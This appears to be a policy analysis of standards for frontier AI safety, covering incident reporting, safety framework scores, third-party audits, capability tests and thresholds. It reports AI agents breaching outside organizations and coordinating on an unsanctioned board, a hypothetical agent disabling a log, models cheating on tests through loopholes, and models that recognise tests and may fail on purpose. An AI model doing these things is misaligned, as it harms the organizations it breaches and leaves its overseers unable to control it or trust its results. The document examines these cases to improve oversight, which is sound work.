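The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

If the EU Code's five days ran from OpenAI's finding, a report would have been due by 25 July. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks among the Code's serious incidents. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so testing a weakened version would not by itself exempt the developer. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a version that has never been on the EU market. The Commission could not have enforced the duty in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's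 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, but the break-in may not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under the state's law, SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

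METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. OpenAI could argue that this was not deception, or that the test was meant to produce attacks. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to produce hacking but not evasion of OpenAI's own controls. If New York's law, which uses the same definition, had been in force, it would have raised the same dispute by 23 July. No US rule clearly covered a real break-in that caused limited damage.

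On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. The EU's five-day reporting limit could have applied to each breach, but outsiders can't work out when the reports were due without knowing when Anthropic discovered the breaches. California probably didn't require a report, because a model can attack the wrong target in a badly configured test without deceiving its developer.

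The third case involved OpenAI and a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. A reporting deadline does little until the developer notices the incident. Even if OpenAI had reported this one as soon as it knew, the government would have heard more than six weeks after it happened.

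OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day deadline. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it learned of the case on or after 26 August. But none of these laws requires developers to report to Australia. California's definition would also exclude the case unless it caused one of the listed harms or the model had deceived OpenAI. The EU's rules might cover it, depending on how serious the breach was and whether the reporting duty extends to harm outside the EU.

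None of the four regimes sets a deadline for telling the organization whose system a model entered. A standard could add a field for when the developer told each affected organization, which would at least expose long delays. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed reports in California, because the state keeps such reports out of public records.

### Which events should count?

Even serious harm is hard to define. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have criticized the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for using vague or undefined terms. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) follows the OECD framework where possible, but it covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and leaves out the separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable models.

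The EU Code treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident. California's SB 53 does so only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower protection chapter also counts theft that results in property damage, so SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways.

The disagreement is greatest over unexpected behaviour that harms nobody. Suppose a coding agent turns off a log because its program then runs faster, and an engineer turns the log back on. One researcher may see an ordinary bug and another an early sign that the model evades oversight. DWT advises companies to make sure their procedures distinguish technical bugs from critical safety incidents. To do that here, staff would have to decide whether the agent was being deceptive and whether it had materially increased a catastrophic risk, and competent assessors could easily disagree.

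New York's earlier bill defined a safety incident more broadly than California does. It included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in Willkie, 2025), wording the state dropped when it adopted California's definition. The OECD's definition is broader still and includes any event that could plausibly lead to harm. For a highly capable model, that might cover a large share of the strange behaviour developers see in training.

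A committee could avoid some of these disputes by listing events that staff can observe without judging the model's intentions. Examples are an agent reaching a system outside its permitted boundary, using a password nobody gave it, working on after a stop command, or altering a log. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases would count because the models reached outside systems. The coding agent's case would also count, although its report could be very short.

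Such a list would miss subtler problems, such as a model that quietly does poor work on safety research. It would also need regular additions and a rule for counting incidents. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. De Mooy points out that current policies attach duties to individual models, although some risks come from agents acting together. The OECD form has an optional field for interactions between AI systems, and a standard could make it compulsory whenever more than one agent took part.

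### Under-reporting, legal risk and trivial reports

Victims of cyberattacks often don't report them when reporting is voluntary. FBI Director Christopher Wray said in January 2023, after the bureau had infiltrated the Hive ransomware group, that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. A legal duty should produce more reports, but authorities cannot penalize a failure to report an incident they never learn about. California's penalty of up to $1 million also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

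Other people therefore need a way to report. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) favour combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports. Both state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This could help in cases like the attack at Hugging Face, which the victim disclosed before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents.

Legal exposure is another reason for companies to hesitate. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and DWT notes that these penalties also cover inaccurate information. A report written within 72 hours may well contain mistakes. A standard form could reduce this risk by separating confirmed facts from preliminary ones, though legislators would have to exempt honest errors from penalties.

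New York's law does not let private parties sue over violations, and a large developer may still argue that someone else caused the harm, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The European Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that view will hold in practice.

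US aviation deals with the same fear by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and close calls. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how schemes run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies.

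Frontier developers could likewise report near misses to a body that cannot fine them and serious incidents to the regulator. The protection would be weaker than in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report describes.

A broad definition could also produce more reports than reviewers can handle. After EU data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches in 2018, the British regulator received about 500 calls a week. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said around a third concerned breaches below the reporting threshold. But NASA's system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, because expert analysts screen them and select those that need more work. NASA also warns that its voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, and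 the same would be true of voluntary reports of AI near misses.

Automated agents could produce trivial events much faster than pilots do. A standard could let developers record these in a few fields and submit them in monthly batches. It could reserve the full report for events that affected someone outside the company, exposed model weights, or continued after staff tried to stop them. Before any government made reporting compulsory, a committee could test these categories on a few months of developers' logs and count how many reports each would produce.

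## Are risk governance and third-party assessment ready to standardize?

An incident report helps only if somebody inside the company has the authority to act on it. Risk governance includes deciding who has that authority, and third-party assessment lets outsiders check whether the company did what it promised. Both have long histories in other industries, so a standards committee would have plenty of existing practice to borrow, but it is less clear how much of it suits frontier developers.

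### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the figures below come from version 3.

The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each company on each criterion using one of seven scores, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

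Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if, on each criterion, it adopted the best commitment found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, challenges and audits | 20% | 75% | 55 |
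| Risk treatment | Security, misuse safeguards, monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | Known risks, the search for new ones, threat scenarios | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, thresholds, conditions for a halt | 17% | 28% | 11 |
| Overall | All four, weighted equally | 18% | 51% | 33 |

The governance ceiling combines measures from several companies. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. Most frameworks contain few of these measures. For example, nine of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

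### Can developers simply borrow good governance?

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could adopt existing practices for governance but may need methods for risk analysis that nobody has developed yet. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators already have board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. In risk analysis, no company in the study specified what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give an acceptable probability.

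The scores for risk treatment fit this explanation. The peer ceiling was 74% for security measures, where developers can copy ordinary cybersecurity practices, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse.

Other results fit it less well. Microsoft and Amazon have long-established corporate governance, yet they scored only 24% and 22% on governance. They may have left good internal procedures out of their frameworks, or those procedures may be harder to transfer to frontier AI than they look. Governance may also have a high ceiling because measures such as a new committee are easier to write down than a reliable estimate of catastrophic risk.

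The peer ceiling also depends partly on SaferAI's own work. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which received the top scores for its risk committee and external audits. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capability. Such a company may find it easier to make strict promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

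The highest-scoring commitments also may not work together. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its advisory group, while Naver leaves the final decision to its board. A company that copied both would still have to settle whether its leadership or its board makes the final decision.

A high score is also no evidence that a company keeps its promises or that its procedures work. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything dangerous.

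Another team might have reached different scores. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed the results. This process helps consistency, but it does not measure whether independent assessors would agree. AI Lab Watch, which uses broader criteria, gave Meta 5%, while this paper gave it 21%. The paper also has small internal inconsistencies, such as listing G42's governance score as 38% in a table and 42% in the discussion.

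The scores also go out of date quickly. They do not reflect version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and xAI changed several uses of "would" to "may". A standard could require a dated list of changes with a reason for each. This would take little work, and an assessor could check the list by comparing two versions of the framework.

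### What safety frameworks and ISO standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001.

| Subject | What the standards supply | What the company frameworks supply |
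|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountable top managers, a separate oversight body, adequate resources | Named roles, though most leave resources unclear |
| Finding risks | A procedure for finding foreseeable risks and recording what is uncertain | A list of catastrophic risks to test for |
| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Model tests, with quick checks that can trigger deeper ones |
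| Deciding what to do | A comparison with stated criteria before and after safeguards | Concrete outcomes, such as Meta's "do not release" |
| Outsiders | Consultation that should influence decisions | Outside tests of models and safeguards |
| Revision | Continual improvement of the whole system | Updates to the policy |

A frontier AI standard could combine the two columns, but it would still have to choose a definition of "risk", because ISO's own standards differ. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a developer that wants to lead the market could record a late product launch as a risk. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition suits public safety better, but it requires probabilities that are still missing for most severe AI risks.

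Responsibility is easier to standardize. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little guidance on how to divide it between different kinds of company. Frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it inside much larger businesses. A standard should therefore specify functions rather than job titles. It could require one person to be responsible for each risk, somebody outside that person's chain of command to review that person's decisions, and the board to be able to reverse them.

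An assessor could check those requirements from appointments, minutes and written objections. Meeting them would not guarantee that anyone seriously challenged a release, because a review committee that approved every release without discussion might pass. The requirements would probably still do more good than harm, because they cost little compared with training a model and an investigator could later find out who had approved what.

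### Independence, access and the right to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three jobs for outside assessors. They may check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They may test the model with their own methods. Or they may add expertise the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for its internal team. An assessor in this last role works much like a contractor, so a standard should not count that work as independent verification.

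The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions for third-party assessment. It comes from evaluators rather than a recognized standards body. SecureBio, which helped develop it, explains how its practices meet AEF-1's requirements on access, conflicts of interest, autonomy, transparency and sensitive information.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls what its public report concludes. Developers see the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it looks bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the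 result, and it discloses the funding either way.

Most of these rules could go into a formal standard now, because an assessor could check them against contracts, access records and published reports, and they would hardly change as models improve. But AEF-1 is a commitment by evaluators, and publication also depends on the developer. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside findings. An evaluator that insists on publishing may not get the next contract. A standard should therefore place the duty on the developer as well.

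People disagree more about how much access an assessor needs. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" to protect trade secrets such as training data and weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have much deeper access, which could include model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, depending on the audit's purpose. They would protect secrets in other ways, such as letting only a few auditors read sensitive files on the company's premises.

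Both groups have a stake in this dispute. The Forum's members would have to open their files to assessors, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Without settling the dispute, a standard could help by requiring every report to list what the assessor requested, received and was refused. Readers could then discount a broad conclusion based on two days of access to the public model.

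Payment is a harder problem because an auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first members. This would weaken the tie between an assessor and its client, but the industry could still favour lenient assessors unless outsiders decided how to spend the money.

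### What could an auditor certify?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The value of such an auditor depends on what it has to check.

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules. AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. NIST has outlined a possible standard on testing AI, but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too quickly. Without an agreed criterion, an auditor could still make some useful statements:

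| Statement | Could an auditor make it now? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its published framework | Yes, where the framework makes firm promises | Whether the framework is good enough |
| The company ran the tests it reported and got these results | Yes, with records and access to nearly the same model | Whether the tests measure the danger |
| The evidence supports the company's conclusion | Only as an expert opinion, with reasons | Whether another expert would agree |
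| The remaining risk is acceptable | No | How much risk is acceptable, and who decides |

An audit finding that a developer followed its own framework can mislead. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a safeguard fails, while another promises to "consider appropriate action". If a safeguard fails at each company and both continue training, only the first has broken its framework. A rule that required audits but let each company choose the wording of its framework would therefore reward vague promises. Auditors should have to list the important decisions that a framework leaves to management's discretion and describe how management used that discretion.

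For the second statement, a standard would need to define what counts as a successful repeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier models do not always give the same answers and that small changes to a prompt can alter the result. A committee could require several runs and a margin of error, and prioritize results close to a threshold, where a small difference could change the decision.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, so that a company cannot pick tests it expects to pass. But two competent auditors could then reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a company could look for the more lenient auditor. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and having a body oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. A standard could also require auditors to record their criteria before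 seeing any results. That would make the disagreement visible, though it would not show which auditor was right.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

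These levels grade the audit rather than the model. An audit that found a company's safeguards terrible could still be Level 2. A standard that used the scale would have to require the findings to be reported beside the level, or buyers might mistake the level for a safety rating.

Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse when one of its main assumptions stops being true. This rule could go into a standard fairly soon. For example, a report on a model without internet access would state that condition and expire when the developer connected the model to the internet.

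## Are the tests of dangerous capabilities settled enough to prescribe?

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests as reported, but that helps little if the tests were poor. A standard could try to prevent poor tests by prescribing how to run them. Suppose a developer asks its model 400 questions about laboratory work to find out whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A committee could write rules for the statistics, the recording of test conditions, how hard the developer must try to draw out the model's full abilities, the questions themselves, and how to judge danger from the score. Rules for statistics and records look nearly ready, but the other three are much less settled.

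### What official bodies have written down

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a standard that NIST hopes the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI will take up. Because testing methods are still changing, the standard would only define terms such as "testing" and "validation", help organizations choose an approach, and list current methods in an appendix. NIST considers the methods for some simpler kinds of machine learning relatively mature, but it warns that evaluators probably cannot be completely certain of some properties of systems based on large language models.

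By 30 July 2026, NIST had released a full draft of a companion text on documenting models and datasets, but the testing text was still an outline. In August, NIST published a separate framework to help organizations design their own tests. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US standards work, contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, mainly because nobody can list everything such a model might be able to do. It contrasted them with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose testers know in advance what to check because it has one kind of input and one task. The Forum also wanted guidance on when to bring in experts such as virologists, and on measuring how much risk a model adds beyond existing tools. These requests are sensible, but the Forum mostly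 pointed NIST to its own reports, which record a consensus among its member companies. The difficulty of listing a model's abilities is also a reason to keep the guidance flexible, since a committee cannot prescribe tests for abilities that nobody has thought of.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network consists of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. This is its first best-practice document, and it is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

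| Status in the document | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Recommended practice | State the purpose before testing; adjust prompts on different questions from those used for the final score; repeat trials; report uncertainty; keep full logs and settings; check automated graders against human ones |
| Open questions | What to prioritize on a small budget; whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice; how to measure a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested |
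| Out of scope | Tests of AI agents, red-teaming, uplift trials, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results |

The document fully covers expert questions but not hacking exercises or uplift trials, although the network says its advice also applies to many tests of agents. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents are next on the network's agenda. Even for the simplest tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

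### Statistics and records

According to the network, a model's answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to make them most predictable, partly because of how providers batch requests. A requirement to run each test several times and report a margin of error should therefore apply to developers as well as auditors.

Requiring a particular formula for that margin of error would be harder to justify. In February 2026, NIST proposed a family of statistical models that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A standard that had prescribed the older formulas would have discouraged evaluators from using the new ones. A standard could instead require developers to state the margin and how they calculated it.

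Testers who keep changing their prompts can end up fitting them to the test's particular questions. To avoid this, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and the rest for the final score. In the virology example, that would leave about 100 of the 400 questions for the final score. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would rise from about 5 points either way to about 10. A hacking test with 40 exercises would have about ten left, with a margin of roughly 30 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a standard should probably require only that the two sets be separate.

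Records of the tests are easier to standardize than the tests themselves. The model report should already give readers the main settings, and the evaluator can keep the rest in logs, including the exact prompts, the version of the testing code and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because some providers run a compressed copy of the model that performs worse than the original. An assessor could check the report against the logs without judging whether the test was any good.

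### How hard must testers try?

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages its memory and tools. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI.

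Either score could be the right one to use. The first is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. The second better shows what Astra can do with tools that suit it. Although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, a hacking test would raise the same problem. A determined attacker would look for the best harness available, so testing with only the standard one could badly underestimate the danger.

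The network handles this by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. It recommends always using the same scoring rules when comparing models, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. This advice is sound, but an assessor can't use it to judge whether the testers have done enough. A minimum number of testing hours would have the same faults as a quota for red-teaming.

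Requiring results at several levels of effort would be more useful. Suppose a model solves 20% of the hacking tasks with a budget of $10 per task, 35% with $100 and 50% with $1,000. Its score was still rising when the testers stopped, so readers should treat 50% as a lower bound. If the score had stayed at 20% throughout, they could be somewhat more confident that extra spending alone would not raise it much, although a better harness still might.

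### Cheating and faulty questions

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A third way of counting gave about 71 hours. Cheating here means getting a good score through a loophole, such as by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

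The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of how to count cheating makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. Neither extreme is obviously correct, because copying the solution doesn't show whether a model could have done the task itself. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only the lowest of the three figures falls within that limit. A committee could require testers to look for cheating and to report the score under each way of counting it, as METR did, but it doesn't yet have a good basis for choosing one.

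The tests themselves may also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore score 84% or less. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. OpenAI found many faulty items in another widely used coding benchmark. A standard that had named either benchmark would have required companies to keep running a faulty test until the committee revised the standard.

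FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with NIST's centre for AI standards and kept the questions private, which helps prevent models from learning the answers in training. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly.

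But keeping test questions secret also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check them. A committee can't print secret questions in a public standard, but it could specify how experts should write and review them, who keeps them, and when to replace them. An independent reviewer could then look for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified before anyone relied on the scores.

### Models that recognize a test

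Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The clues may be an artificial scenario, a familiar question format or a password that is too easy to find. A model's written reasoning sometimes states that it may be in a test, and the model may then behave differently than it would with an ordinary user.

The effect of a model recognizing a test depends on what the test measures. If a model gets a virology question right, it has the knowledge whether or not it noticed the test. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model that recognized the test could have failed on purpose. In a test of whether an agent will misuse a password, even a good result is in doubt, because the agent may behave well only when it suspects somebody is watching.

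A fixed test makes this worse. Companies would use the same scenarios for years, people would discuss them online, and later models would train on those discussions. A model could learn to recognize the style of the official test without seeing the questions. Replacing the questions would not help much if the new ones followed the same prescribed format.

The network tells evaluators to report when a model expresses awareness of being tested and to discuss how this might affect the results. Evaluators can search transcripts automatically and check a sample by hand. If a model mentions the test in 10% of its transcripts, they can compare its behaviour in those with its behaviour in the other 90%. But they can't tell in how many of the others the model was aware of the test and didn't mention it, and the network says measuring this is still a research problem. A limit on expressed awareness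 could do harm, because a developer could meet it by training the model to stop mentioning the test.

### From a score to a danger

Even if a test is well run and the model neither cheats nor recognises that it is being tested, the score still has to be interpreted. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* lists how well pre-release tests predict real-world risks among the open questions at NIST's centre. A model might answer virology questions well but give little help to someone who has never handled cells. Another might score poorly but supply the one step that an attacker was missing.

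A test can also measure the wrong thing. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests without considering that users could cheaply remove its safeguards. The result described the model as released, but was a poor guide to what people could do with it.

Uplift trials measure more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly give some people access to a model and others only, say, an internet search, then compare how well they do. Medicine and psychology have used randomized trials for decades, so a standards committee could borrow many of their rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) builds on four established principles for experiments, which cover the statistics, whether the model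 caused the difference, whether the test measured the intended ability, and whether the result holds elsewhere. It adds a fifth on transparency and repeatability. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, which revealed methodological problems at every stage of a study. Some practitioners are starting to address these problems with shared libraries of tasks and versions of the test software labelled by date.

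Official guidance on these trials is still at an early stage. NIST released a first draft on 24 November 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

A trial can be well designed and still leave the danger unclear. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help and 5 of 50 complete it without. The success rate doubles, but with groups this small the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain it. A trial with 500 people in each group would largely settle whether the model helped. It would not show how many people would attempt an attack, or whether they would fail at the other steps involved.

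### Codifying the settled parts

Supporters of early standards can accept most of these objections and still want rules on statistics and disclosure now. These rules would require a developer to state its margin of error, keep its logs, separate the questions used for adjusting prompts from those used for the final score, and say how it treated cheating. They would not need to name a benchmark or a harness, so they could stay the same if the best harness or formula changed next year.

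Paskov and colleagues go further and propose a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions to maintain and update standards for these tests. They warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods. The group could revise its advice on elicitation much faster than an ISO committee, but it would need steady funding and access to recent models.

Governments could also run common tests themselves, because a developer could still run a weak test and describe it honestly. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports on a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen and will start with only a few datasets and tasks. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results. A government institute can drop a faulty test as soon as it finds the error, while a standard may take years to revise. This is a good reason to let such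 institutes choose the tests instead of prescribing them in a standard.

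## Can capability thresholds be fixed in a standard?

However well a test is run, developers still have to decide which results are too dangerous. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A standard could replace each company's thresholds with common ones, but a committee would first have to agree on several judgements behind each threshold.

### Five judgements behind a threshold

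A developer starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use its AI system to cause severe harm. The developer then describes the ability that would make this possible, chooses tests to detect that ability, decides which safeguards would be enough, and accepts the risk that remains.

| Step | Example | Agreement between developers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice uses a model to make a known virus | Broad on the types of threat, weaker on how much harm counts |
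| Enabling ability | The model can guide someone with a basic science degree | Similar wording, but different users and points of comparison |
| Test | Expert questions or an uplift trial | No common score, and the tests are unsettled |
| Sufficient safeguards | Filters that users cannot reliably get around | Similar aims, but each company judges its own safeguards |
| Accepted remaining risk | A small chance that someone succeeds anyway | No common figure |

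The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes an emerging consensus on three types of threat: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. All six member companies it lists have frameworks that cover at least two of these.

Governments and developers agree less on how severe the harm must be. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons concerns consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model could plausibly help cause a disaster that meets SB 53's threshold long before it could help cause one on the scale of COVID-19.

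The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds for dangerous ability from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which take safeguards into account. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two assessors could easily disagree about that, because nobody has said how much risk may remain.

### The same model at three companies

The wording below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the wording for Anthropic comes from its July 2026 policy. The cyber entries for OpenAI are the company's general definitions of High and Critical, which apply to all the risks it tracks.

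| Company | Biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons | None |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Critical: help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | High: "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical: create a "qualitatively new threat vector" |
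| Google DeepMind | Help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | None listed | A level that may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards |

A model might be able to operate laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen on its own, but not design a new one. Under OpenAI's wording, this model would be Critical, the company's highest level. It could reach only the lower of Anthropic's biological thresholds, because the higher one is for novel weapons.

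Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline used to measure its added risk. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model allows anything "net new" compared with existing tools, including other frontier models. A model that only matched a competitor's freely downloadable one could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's.

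A baseline that moves with the market can also let risk build up. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise it to about 2.6 times the original level, even though each complied. With a fixed baseline and the same 10% allowance, the second such release would exceed the limit. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others release dangerous models anyway.

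Two decisions from September 2026 show how hard it is to compare developers' results. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, a first for one of its models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The two results concern different threats, so they don't show that Astra is the more dangerous model. Anthropic may still manage cyber risks in other ways, but its policy no longer has a cyber threshold among its main thresholds, so readers can't use thresholds to compare the two companies' judgements of those risks.

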